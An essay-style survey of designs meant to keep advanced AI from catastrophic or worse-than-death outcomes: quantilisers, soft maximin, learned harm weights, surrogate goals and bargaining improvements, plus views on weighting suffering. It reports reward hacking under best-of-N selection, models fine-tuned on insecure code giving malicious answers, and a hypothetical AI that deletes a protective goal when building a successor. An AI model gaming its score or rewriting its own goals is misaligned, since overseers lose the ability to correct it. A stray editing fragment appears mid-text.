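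An experiment with simulated robots suggests that it may not. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm whose controller proposes up to 75 short sequences of actions. A second simulator predicts the result of each. One selection rule sets a ceiling of zero on predicted harm by discarding every sequence with a predicted safety violation, such as contact with a person's hand. It then searches for goods by choosing the remaining sequence that makes the most progress on the task.

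The researchers added random errors, typically about 10 centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects. The rule picked an unsafe sequence in 95 of the saved decisions when choosing from 5 candidates, and in 161 of the same decisions when choosing from 75. A wider search was more likely to find a sequence that looked safe and made good progress but was dangerous. A stricter ceiling wouldn't remove these choices, because their predicted harm was already zero.

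Wider search reduced violations overall. Under Khattar and colleagues' main rule, which gave equal weight to safety and progress, going from 1 candidate to 75 reduced the share of attempts with a violation from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent across all 60 tasks and three kinds of prediction error. With accurate predictions, the share fell to 4.5 per cent. The errors therefore removed most of the possible gain in safety, and in some tasks they caused wider search to increase violations.

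### Choosing at random among good options

A satisficing agent might also meet its target by building a maximiser to do the work, since a maximiser would be very good at meeting it. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor that may avoid this. Her agent, called a quantiliser, starts with a list of ordinary actions, such as everything a person might do in its place, each weighted by how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks these actions by its objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to the weights. If people would rarely hand a task to a maximiser, the quantiliser will rarely do so either.

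Let D(a) be the probability that a person would take action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. The quantiliser drops every action outside the best fraction q and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. This multiplies each remaining probability by 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be a cost that the objective fails to count, and assume it is never negative. Then

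expected cost = sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of D(a) × c(a) / q = ordinary expected cost / q

A quantiliser that draws from the best tenth of actions therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. Suppose one ordinary action in a thousand is a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm, and the others do none. Ordinary behaviour does 1 unit of harm on average. If the disaster has the highest score, a maximiser always chooses it and does 1,000 units of harm. The quantiliser chooses it one time in a hundred, so it does 10 units on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this with picking at random from a large heap of apples, only one of which is rotten.

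In the selection model with a correlation of 0.5, an agent that picks the least harmful of a thousand options has expected goods of −1.62 and expected harm of −3.24. If it instead draws from the least harmful tenth, expected goods are −0.88 and expected harm is −1.75. It gives up fewer goods but also removes less harm, and it still loses half a unit of goods per unit of harm removed. Ranking options by goods minus harm and drawing from the best tenth works better, giving expected goods of 0.88 and expected harm of −0.88.

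Quantilising is useful mainly because it protects against strange options. Suppose one of the thousand options has goods of −6 and harm of −4, like the one that resembled ending the human race. An agent that minimises harm would almost always take it, while the quantiliser would take it about once in a hundred choices.

Which method gives the best guarantee depends on what the objective might be missing. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the value of an action into the stated score and a hidden part. If actions can be far worse than the score suggests but only slightly better, some quantiliser gives the best guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either maximising or imitating people gives a better guarantee than quantilising. If both are unlimited, only imitation guarantees anything. *When to use quantilization*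 argues that this last case fits a fully general, autonomous agent, whose actions could have complex effects far into the future. It leaves open whether some narrower but important tasks meet the condition that favours quantilisers.

Even when the condition holds, imitation may be the better choice under the bound. Suppose the scores of ordinary actions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and ordinary behaviour has an average hidden cost of k. The best tenth of actions scores 1.75 above average, but its hidden cost could be as high as 10k. It guarantees more value than imitation only if k is below about 0.19. For the best hundredth to guarantee more than the best tenth, k must be below about 0.01. A narrower choice of actions is therefore worth the risk only when people's ordinary behaviour is already very safe.

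Ordinary human behaviour is often a poor baseline. If human operators cause a serious accident once in every 10,000 decisions, a quantiliser that draws from the best 1% of their decisions could cause one in every 100 and still be within the bound. Ordinary behaviour may also be too cautious about a particular harm. If a hospital usually keeps older patients in bed, a quantiliser that favours care plans with the fewest falls that week will mostly draw plans with even more bed rest.

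The bound also applies only to a single choice. Suppose a disastrous plan has three steps, and a person would take each with a probability of one in ten. A person would complete the plan once in a thousand attempts, but an agent that draws from the best tenth at every step could complete it every time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by assuming that the hidden harm from each step is independent of the harm from the others. Under this assumption, computing the agent's behaviour is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The assumption fails for the three-step plan, though, because its steps do harm only in combination.

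Carey tested quantilisers in three simple simulated games, giving each agent a flawed score and recordings of people playing. In one, an agent had to drive a car out of a valley to a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being further to the right. The maximiser parked on the right-hand hill and never finished. In another, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely.

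Quantilisers beat the maximiser in all three games. They did substantially better than imitation of the players only in the hopping game, with q at 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game. These agents learned from limited recordings and only approximated a true quantiliser, so the results don't refute the theory, but they give little reason to prefer a quantiliser to a good imitator.

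Language-model developers use a related idea when they penalise an assistant for moving too far from the original model. Their penalty restricts the average change in the model's answers, but doesn't set a fixed limit, as a quantilizer does, on how much likelier any single answer can become. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, this similarity is less important than Taylor's optimality result. If we know only that ordinary behaviour has limited expected harm, no other method scores higher than a quantilizer for a given limit on worst-case expected harm.

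Tests with language models have also used softer selection, in which the system draws one of n answers at random, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that always taking the highest-scoring answer eventually lowered true quality as n grew. With a well-tuned degree of randomness, quality reached its peak and stayed there. However, a second reward model supplied the "true" quality, so the test did not measure what people thought of the answers.

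Khattar and colleagues found a smaller benefit in their robots. When the simulated arm responded too strongly to commands, softer, more random selection from 75 candidates raised the share of tasks completed safely from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent and reduced violations from 9.5 to 7.2 per cent. It helped less when the errors were in the positions of objects. No single degree of randomness worked best in every case, and too much randomness lost most of the benefit.

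*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that satisficing and quantilising would reduce an advanced AI's performance too much for the safety they bring, because they restrict its abilities uniformly, even where there is no danger. The quantiliser's smaller reduction in harm in the selection model is an example of this loss. But the robots completed more tasks safely with softer selection, so limiting the search does not cause this loss when the highest scores are often wrong.

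### Protecting whatever is doing worst

Another approach changes how the agent combines harm with everything else. Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued in 2018 that an AI should keep its objectives separate instead of adding them into a single score. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021), Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas say that a single set of values is hard to find because people disagree with one another and one person can hold conflicting values. Their methods start from loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than we welcome an equal gain.

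A strict version, called maximin, ranks options only by whichever objective is doing worst. A soft version gives the worst objective most of the weight but still counts the others. One common formula, for three goods with scores x, y and z, is

soft minimum = −(1/α) × ln(e^−αx + e^−αy + e^−αz)

A larger α brings the formula closer to strict maximin. The table uses α = 1 and hypothetical plans for two men in the care service. Comfort here means freedom from pain.

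| Plan | Safety | Closeness | Comfort | Sum | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man, plan 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 18 | 1.00 |
| First man, plan 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 4.45 |
| Second man, plan 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 17 | 1.00 |
| Second man, plan 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 9.2 | 1.09 |

For the first man, an agent that adds up the scores chooses plan 1, which leaves him safe, comfortable and almost alone. An agent that uses the soft minimum chooses plan 2, which gives up 5 units of safety and comfort for 4 units of closeness. It does this without anyone having decided in advance that closeness needed protection, provided that someone included closeness among the scores.

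The second man has a painful illness that no treatment can do much about. Comfort is always his lowest score, so the soft minimum selects plan 2, which takes away half his safety and half his closeness to make him 0.2 units more comfortable. When the lowest score reflects a harm that can barely be relieved, protecting the lowest score comes very close to giving that harm lexical priority.

With α at 0.5, the formula selects plan 2 for the first man and plan 1 for the second, which most people would probably prefer. But α has to be set as carefully as λ, the penalty weight. The units matter too. If the service scored safety out of 100 and everything else out of 10, safety would rarely be the lowest score and would get little protection.

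With some formulas, an agent could raise its score by making a good worse. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines a smooth maximum as an average of the scores, weighted so that higher ones count for more. Reversing the sign of the exponent turns it into a smooth minimum. With α = 1 and two goods at 1 and 2, the smooth minimum is 1.27. If the second good rises from 2 to 4, the result falls to 1.14, because that good now has so little weight.

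Research on soft maximin for separate goods is still limited to toy problems. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith et al., 2022) compared several formulas in small simulated worlds that other researchers had built. Agents using a formula that combined an exponential penalty for losses with a logarithmic reward for gains learned faster than those using the leading existing method. Their faster learning is only weak evidence about whether the formula would protect a neglected good in a person's life.

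Researchers have applied related methods to language models. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues trained models to do as well as possible for whichever group of users they served worst, treating groups of people, rather than goods, as the separate objectives. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) presents a training method for several objectives that settles at a Pareto stationary point, roughly one from which no small change improves every objective at once. That rules out waste, but it doesn't protect a neglected good, since the locked playground is also on the Pareto frontier.

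### Learning the weight from people

All three designs contain a number that somebody has to set in advance. An agent could instead treat the weight on harm as unknown and learn it from people, as Russell proposes. One version of this is inverse reward design, described by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017. The agent treats the objective its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind.

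Suppose a designer considers only the tall climbing frames, A, and the locked gate, D. She decides that the frames are too dangerous and writes λ = 6. Any λ above 1.67 would have led to the same choice, so the agent can infer from her 6 only that the right weight is probably above 1.67. Later, the designs with lower frames, B, and rubber matting, C, become available. An agent that took the 6 literally would still lock the gate. An agent that considers λ = 2 and λ = 6 equally likely would build C, because C's expected score of 1 is the highest of the four.

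The agent would do better still by asking about λ. If λ is 2, it can build C for a score of 3, and if λ is 6, it can lock the gate for a score of 0. The average is 1.5, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the score by less than 0.5. An assistance game generalises this idea. In it, the agent tries to do well by a person's objective without knowing what it is, and the person's actions help it find out.

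Uncertainty can also bring back the original problem. A very cautious agent might judge each design by its lowest possible score. A, B and C score lowest at λ = 6, where all three scores are negative, so the agent locks the gate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a milder form of caution for language models, subtracting a penalty from an answer's estimated quality when the estimate is uncertain. This works if the penalty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. It should help against flawed estimates, but it also lowers the scores of good ideas that nobody has tried.

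Tests of language-model agents have so far covered only parts of this design. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that agents became substantially safer, and hardly less helpful, when they were explicitly allowed to quit risky or ambiguous tasks. Most had a strong tendency to act and needed specific instructions to overcome it. An agent that was unsure of people's values might well quit such tasks too, but these agents were following an instruction and weren't estimating how much weight people give to harm.

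Khattar and colleagues adjusted the weights by fitting the balance between safety and progress to results from the accurate simulator. In the hardest tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly, the robot safely completed 43 of 50 attempts with the fitted weights and 34 with the original weights, using the same soft selection. Across a wider set of tasks, the fitted weights made little difference with that arm, and they worsened both safety and completion with an arm that responded too weakly. Fitting the weights was not a general solution even for correcting unreliable predictions, which is easier than learning what people value.

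Hadfield-Menell's group tested inverse reward design in a gridworld containing lava that the designer had not thought about, and their agent avoided the lava. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues applied an assistance game to a much larger problem in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from blocks. Their assistant had to infer which of an enormous number of possible structures a person was building. In a study with human players, the assistant reduced the number of actions players needed. But a half-finished house is fairly clear evidence of what its builder wants, whereas the penalty weight on harm is much harder to infer from what people do.

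Suppose a parent chooses B over C. If she knows how much harm each design does, her λ is below 1.5, because B has 3 more units of goods for 2 more units of harm. But perhaps her λ is 2.5 and she thinks B does only 2 units of harm instead of 3. She would then score B at 3 and C at 2.5. With the true figures, B would score 0.5 and C 2.5, so she would have wanted C. An agent that assumes she knew the true figures will infer too low a λ and choose designs that injure her child more than she would accept.

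Watching her for longer might not be enough. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits many combinations of values and ways of choosing. Someone who always builds the most enjoyable playground may value fun and choose well, or may hate fun and choose as badly as possible. They also showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out such absurd combinations. People find the second explanation ridiculous because they already assume a great deal about one another, and designers would have to build some of those assumptions into the agent. An agent designed to assume that people overestimate dramatic dangers will infer a lower λ from the same choices than one designed to assume that people are careless.

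## Designing AI systems to stay far from the worst outcomes

An AI that learns what people value also learns what they dread. In most of the designs so far, such knowledge counts as progress, because an agent is less likely to sacrifice a good it knows about. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how it could also be dangerous. He uses "hyperexistential risk" for any advanced AI whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paper clips. He argues that an AI's design should be far from any design that would produce such an outcome, so that no simple error can turn one into the other.

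### A good objective and its opposite

Suppose a formula V scores every possible world by its value to people. An AI that maximises V brings about the best world it can reach. If a fault puts a minus sign in front of V, the AI brings about the worst world it can reach. That world will be worse the more precisely V captures human values, whereas an AI built to make paper clips would only avoid making them if it had the same fault.

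An accurate V can also do damage through extortion. If an AI maximises V but gives in to threats, the most effective threat against it is to bring about the world that V ranks lowest. Other agents therefore have a reason to make that threat, and they may carry it out if the AI refuses.

Sign errors do happen. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. They had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the bug rewarded the model for text it was meant to avoid, and it learned to write little else, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished, but the mistake was easy to undo.

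Yudkowsky accepts designs that are closer to extinction than to fates worse than death. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very similar to one that gets −34, and engineers try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. He thinks trying to prevent such errors is probably the best anyone can do about extinction, because an AI powerful enough to save the world would need only a small change to destroy it. Designers can stay well away from fates worse than death, however, because most simple objectives would lead a powerful AI to kill people rather than keep them alive in misery.

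### A decoy worst outcome

One apparent solution is to give the AI an objective that ranks some harmless outcome below the worst world in V. Yudkowsky considers the objective U = V + W, where W treats writing a certain long, meaningless number on a piece of paper as the worst possible event. If the sign of U flips, the AI fills the universe with these papers, which is no worse than filling it with paper clips. An extortionist would threaten to print them. This works only if every additional paper lowers U, and printing lowers it by more than cruelty would with the same resources. If only the first paper mattered, the faulty AI would print one and use everything else to minimise V.

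Yudkowsky rejects this design because the AI would delete W. A capable AI can change its objective or build a successor, and it evaluates such changes by its current objective. That objective treats the papers as a catastrophe, but nobody would print them if W did not single them out. The AI can therefore prevent the catastrophe by building a successor whose objective is only V, which removes the protection that W provided.

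His fix is to choose an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once without anyone causing it. If the AI deleted W, its successor would let the event happen, so the AI has a reason to keep W. That reason may be too weak if the AI expects far more of these events from extortionists than from nature.

The repair also creates a weighting problem. W must weigh enough to be the worst outcome, yet the AI should spend only a little effort preventing the event, or it will neglect V. Whether both are possible depends on how quickly effort reduces the risk. The following calculation is this reference's own, with invented numbers. Suppose the event is certain to happen if the AI does nothing, costs w units of V if it happens, and each unit of effort spent on preventing it costs one unit of V. The AI then chooses its effort e to minimise

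e + w × remaining risk

The best level of effort, e, is √w − 1 if the remaining risk is 1/(1 + e), and the natural logarithm of w if the risk falls as exp(−e).

| Weight on W | Effort if risk is 1/(1 + e) | Effort if risk is exp(−e) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 13.8 |

With the slower fall in risk and a weight of 10,000, an AI with 100 units of V would spend 99 of them trying to prevent a meaningless event, which would still have a 1 per cent chance of happening. With the faster fall, the AI would spend only about 14 units, even with a weight of a million. A designer should therefore look for an event that can be prevented by independent safeguards that each cut the remaining risk by the same fraction.

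Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a different solution, which Stuart Armstrong suggested. The designer picks two excellent outcomes, scores one of them 1 and the other −1, and scores everything else 0. An AI that maximises this objective aims for the first outcome, and if the sign is flipped, it aims for the second. The solution depends on assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes the AI can bring about. It also treats all other outcomes as equal, so if neither excellent outcome is attainable, the AI has no reason to prefer a decent world to a terrible one.

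### An AI that never learns the full set of values

Yudkowsky's own preference, at least for early systems, is an AI that contains no representation of V. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid every impact that its operators haven't approved. Terrible impacts would be avoided along with all the others, so the AI wouldn't need a description of which ones are terrible. If the sign of its objective flipped, it might still kill everyone, but it would lack the information to find a state that people consider worse than death.

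Such an AI can't pursue human values in general, because any information that would let it identify V would also let it identify the worst world according to V. Its operators could ask it to design a vaccine, but not to make the world as good as possible. Yudkowsky accepts this limit and concludes that an early AI should not have the goal of learning all human values. At least while the technology is new, his principle therefore conflicts with Russell's proposal to build machines that keep learning what people want.

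He makes a possible exception for an AI that learns from examples people have labelled, provided they give the same label, "bad", to death and everything worse. The AI would learn to avoid both a massacre and a torture chamber without learning which is worse. He warns that errors might still lead it to the full V in subtle ways. An AI that knows a toothache is worse than an itch, and a broken leg worse than a toothache, might infer which outcomes are worse still.

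A reader of the entry objected that this AI would have no preference if it had to choose between extinction and something worse, and that it wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die. Operators could keep such decisions for themselves, but only if they were still alive and in control. Another reader doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of knowledge, because values are mostly comparisons. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that with being in pain. This objection is strong against an AI that learns values from people's choices while trying not to learn what they fear, but weaker against one that works from a list of approved impacts.

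Today's language models don't follow the principle, since they are trained on vast amounts of human writing, which describes most of what people fear. There is also evidence that small changes in training can make them behave maliciously. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises experiments by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On unrelated questions, the models' answers sometimes included malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. In some models, up to half of the answers were misaligned. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

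The experiments show that training on a narrow task can move a model much further towards malice than the task would suggest, although these models weren't maximising −V and many of their answers were normal. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies how traits such as spitefulness and sadism arise in language models. One countermeasure, inoculation prompting, trains the model with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The model then shows the trait much less often, although later research found that prompts similar to the instruction could still bring it out.

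### Near misses

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik uses "near miss" for an AI that is almost aligned with human values but not quite. His extreme example is an AI with a flipped sign in its goal, so that it maximises what it was meant to minimise. In a slightly more realistic example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is a little wrong, and it creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. An AI indifferent to minds would not have tried to fill the universe with them.

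Ordinary instructions can fail in the same way. In 2016, attackers sent John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, a message meant to trick him into giving away his email password. A campaign worker meant to warn that the message was illegitimate but typed "legitimate". The attackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no damage.

Tomasik uses a calculation to show how near misses could make it harmful to give an AI values that oppose suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that could exist. An AI that opposes suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, whereas an AI whose goal has its sign flipped would create all the suffering it could. If giving an AI values that oppose suffering brings more than a one in a million chance of a flipped sign, it does more harm than good on average.

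He calls this calculation simplistic and doesn't accept its conclusion about concern for suffering in general, though he is less sure about writing that concern explicitly into an AI. The threshold depends entirely on how much suffering the future is assumed to contain otherwise. If that is a thousandth of the possible suffering, the chance of a flipped sign would have to exceed one in a thousand. Developers can reduce that chance, for example by having independent teams specify the objective and checking that their versions agree.

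Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse than other failures overall. An almost aligned AI might understand enough to avoid the worst agonies, while an AI that aimed only to make paper clips would simulate creatures in agony if that were useful. But Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI that learns values from human history might give too much weight to those that caused suffering. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper sexual dreams, and they thought preventing these mattered more than preventing pain.

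### Whether alignment work raises or lowers suffering risk

The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to align AI with human values, and zero if alignment succeeds perfectly. Tomasik infers that the risk peaks somewhere in between. Further alignment research increases the risk before the peak and reduces it afterwards.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in an online exchange that the world will pass the peak anyway. He was replying to Michael St Jules, who had asked whether safety work might increase suffering risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) by preventing extinction. Byrnes compared building an AI to throwing a dart. The bullseye has a very high score, some other parts of the board have hugely negative scores, and missing the board scores zero, as with a paper-clip maker that creates no minds. If the dart were going to miss the board, better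 aim could be harmful.

Everyone who builds an AI wants it to do what they want, and Byrnes thinks that obvious techniques will be enough to give it roughly, but not exactly, the goals its builders intend. Further safety work would then mostly shift the AI's goals away from dangerous errors and towards the intended ones, reducing both extinction and suffering risks. He added that this depends on the kind of AI he considers most likely, and that other kinds might end up with essentially random goals.

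St Jules wasn't convinced that moving towards the centre reduces suffering risks, even if the dart is sure to hit the board. An AI with values closer to human ones might take more interest in creating conscious beings, some of which might suffer. It might also come into conflict with other agents that could threaten those beings. Byrnes replied that safety research need not aim to give an AI the full range of human values, and might even show that doing so is too dangerous. St Jules thought safety research was hard to separate from that aim in practice, because research on learning values might help someone pursue it anyway.

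Byrnes and St Jules came closest to agreement on particular pieces of work. Studying what happens when a cosmic ray flips a bit in a computer's memory seems useful on almost any view, while other research could plausibly help or harm. Byrnes thought most technical safety work was of the useful kind, but St Jules was much less sure. Commercial chatbots support Byrnes's claim that developers will try to make AI do what they want, whether or not they worry about catastrophe. Chatbots provide much less evidence about whether the last steps towards that goal are safe.

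Aligned AI may not be as good an outcome as the bullseye comparison suggests. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could preserve society's moral blind spots and even lock them in. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* concludes that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent suffering risks from AI.

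### Fallback goals

Sotala and Gloor expect general alignment work to reduce suffering risks, because most people don't want enormous suffering. They also recommend safeguards for cases where alignment fails. Building a future with as much value as possible may require getting many details right, and they think it is much easier to give an AI goals that merely prevent a future worse than nothing. For example, an AI could have the limited task of giving people time to solve alignment more carefully.

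Another safeguard is a fallback goal, which is simpler and less ambitious than the main goal and replaces it if it fails certain safety tests. People with different values would have to agree on the tests, and the fallback would have to take over only when the main goal had failed them. Choosing the fallback is also difficult. "Minimise suffering" would turn the AI into Russell and Norvig's machine, which ends human suffering by killing all humans, just when its other values had failed. Sotala and Gloor add that if several powerful AIs existed, the others could coerce an AI with this goal by creating suffering or threatening to.

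### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal gives an extortionist something harmless to threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea. In Baumann's example, Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob makes the sphere, she loses nothing she originally cared about.

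The new goal shouldn't distract Alice when nobody is threatening her, so Baumann chose an object that hardly ever occurs naturally. It also helps if Alice considers larger spheres worse, because Bob can then raise the stakes with a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat. Bob has to believe that her values have really changed. The sphere threat should also be about as useful to him as the original threat. If it is less useful, he may return to the original threat or punish her for the change, and if it is more useful, he will threaten her more often. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this balance is hard to achieve because the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

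Yudkowsky's objection to the decoy applies here too. Once Alice hates platinum spheres, she has a reason to stop hating them, because then nobody would make one to threaten her. Baumann replies that she could also value keeping her new values, or follow a decision theory that chooses the best policy in advance and sticks to it. He admits it isn't clear how to build in such a commitment without also blocking changes she might later need to make.

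Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In one example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless the business leaves a market. The surrogate threat is to burn $100, which costs the rival the same and does the business no harm. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios and checked whether a model responded the same way to both kinds of threat.

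Simply instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than two other methods. One fine-tuned the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones. The other used three separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and ask for a response to the translation. The two methods matched the model's ordinary responses about equally well, but the three-prompt method had fewer side effects on the model's other behaviour. A fourth method added fine-tuning for the translation step to the three-prompt method.

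Separating the prompts helps with a problem that resembles Yudkowsky's objection. A model given the original threat to burn money may give in less often because burning money hurts nobody. The translated threat alone gives it no such reason to respond differently. However, the tests allowed models only to give in or refuse, and did not measure whether a real extortionist would believe in the surrogate goal.

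### Making conflict less costly without taking sides

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3.

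The players agree in advance to play a copy of the game with tokens, in which a payoff of v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. The −9 becomes −2, the 1 becomes 3, the 3 becomes 4 and the 5 stays the same. The new payoffs keep their order and relative spacing, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, but no outcome is worse for anyone. The players don't have to agree on who would have won. To achieve this improvement, they use an extra option that only the second player has, which is worth 8 to the first player and 0 to the second. The first player then gives the second 3 if only the first dared, and 5 if only the second did.

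The worst outcome can still happen. If both players choose the "dare" token, they randomise between a real crash and both swerving, and to average −2 they have to crash five times in twelve. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) distinguishes arrangements like this one, which deliver their payoffs only on average, from those that deliver them exactly. That difference would matter a great deal in a war between powerful AIs.

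Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that letting players pay each other, or sell an outside party a contract that depends on the result, makes such improvements possible in many more games. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another approach, called renegotiation, which keeps the agents' original demands but replaces a wasteful conflict with something better for both. For example, two AIs might agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

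Agents may still refuse such agreements. DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that an agent may make higher demands if conflict becomes less harmful, much as insured people may take more risks. Others will therefore want evidence that the agreement hasn't raised its demands. The agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which is another bargaining problem. DiGiovanni also discusses a gap that Oesterheld found in the theory. Showing that an agreement is better than the agents' default strategies doesn't show that they would choose it over every other alternative.

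An ordinary safety rule could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible protection against misalignment. But if a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody could approve the change, and the surviving AI would remain exposed to threats against its original values. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans, and expects it to add very little risk. The exception would need careful wording, because an AI with bad goals might describe some other change to its values as a surrogate goal.

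## How much weight suffering should get

To keep an AI far from fates worse than death, designers need some idea of which fates those are, and that depends on how suffering weighs against happiness. People may agree about everything a future contains and still disagree about whether it is better than an empty one. One person may think that one unit of happiness makes up for a unit of suffering, another that it takes ten, and a third that no amount is enough.

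Positions that give suffering more weight than happiness are usually called negative utilitarianism. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes four versions, which appear below after the classical view that happiness and suffering weigh the same.

| View | Happiness that makes up for a pinprick | Happiness that makes up for torture |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | an equal amount | an equal amount |
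| Extra weight | more than an equal amount | more than an equal amount |
| Threshold | some amount | no amount |
| Lexical priority | no amount | no amount |
| Suffering alone counts | no amount | no amount |

Under lexical priority, happiness still decides between two outcomes with the same suffering. If suffering alone counts, happiness doesn't do even that.

Jeremy Bentham, J. J. C. Smart and Torbjörn Tännsjö belong to the classical tradition, and Ord is sympathetic to it. Jamie Mayerfeld argued in the 1990s for a moral asymmetry between happiness and suffering. David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, holds that no amount of fun can outweigh the horrors of Auschwitz, which Ord reads as a threshold view. Magnus Vinding, co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, gives priority to suffering so extreme that the sufferer finds it unbearable. Knutsson (2019)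 defends the strictest position, which gives no moral weight to happiness, in *The world destruction argument*.

text's source material, if any, and none was added.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The idea goes back to Karl Popper, who wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, and above all that one man's pleasure cannot outweigh another man's pain. But Popper proposed this as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerance and resistance to tyranny, and later said that he never meant it as a test of right action. Ord concludes that Popper was not a negative utilitarian, and adds that no mainstream philosopher ever has been. Critics dispute both claims. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* objects that Ord's essay misrepresents Popper's moral and political views, and Knutsson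 (2016) complains that the essay makes strong claims without pointing readers to the published work that disputes them.

How people spend their time and money is weak evidence of which row of the table they belong in. Someone may devote a career to relieving pain because an hour of that work does more good than an hour spent making contented people happier. Ord thinks this attitude is perfectly reasonable and expects nearly all classical utilitarians to share it.

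### The case for extra weight

Popper wrote that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a man happier who is doing well anyway. Ord replies that the example changes two things at once, because the sufferer is worse off than the other man and also needs relief rather than more happiness. We can separate the two by imagining a choice between sparing a very fortunate person a minor pain and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would give the happiness, or who hesitates, cares at least partly about helping the worst off, which doesn't require giving suffering special weight. The test is fair but hard to apply, since making a wretched person happier usually relieves some misery too.

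Another argument for counting only suffering concerns having children. Most people think it wrong to create a child who is certain to have a miserable life, but hardly anyone thinks a couple does wrong by not having a happy child. The difference is easy to explain if suffering counts and happiness doesn't, but not if suffering merely gets extra weight. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, a life with 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering has a net value of 50, so it would still be better to have the child.

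The asymmetry therefore supports something other than a high exchange rate, perhaps the idea that the happiness of people who don't yet exist adds no value, or that creating happiness is good but optional. Ord accepts neither idea, but he points out that someone who holds either can still care about the happiness of people who already exist.

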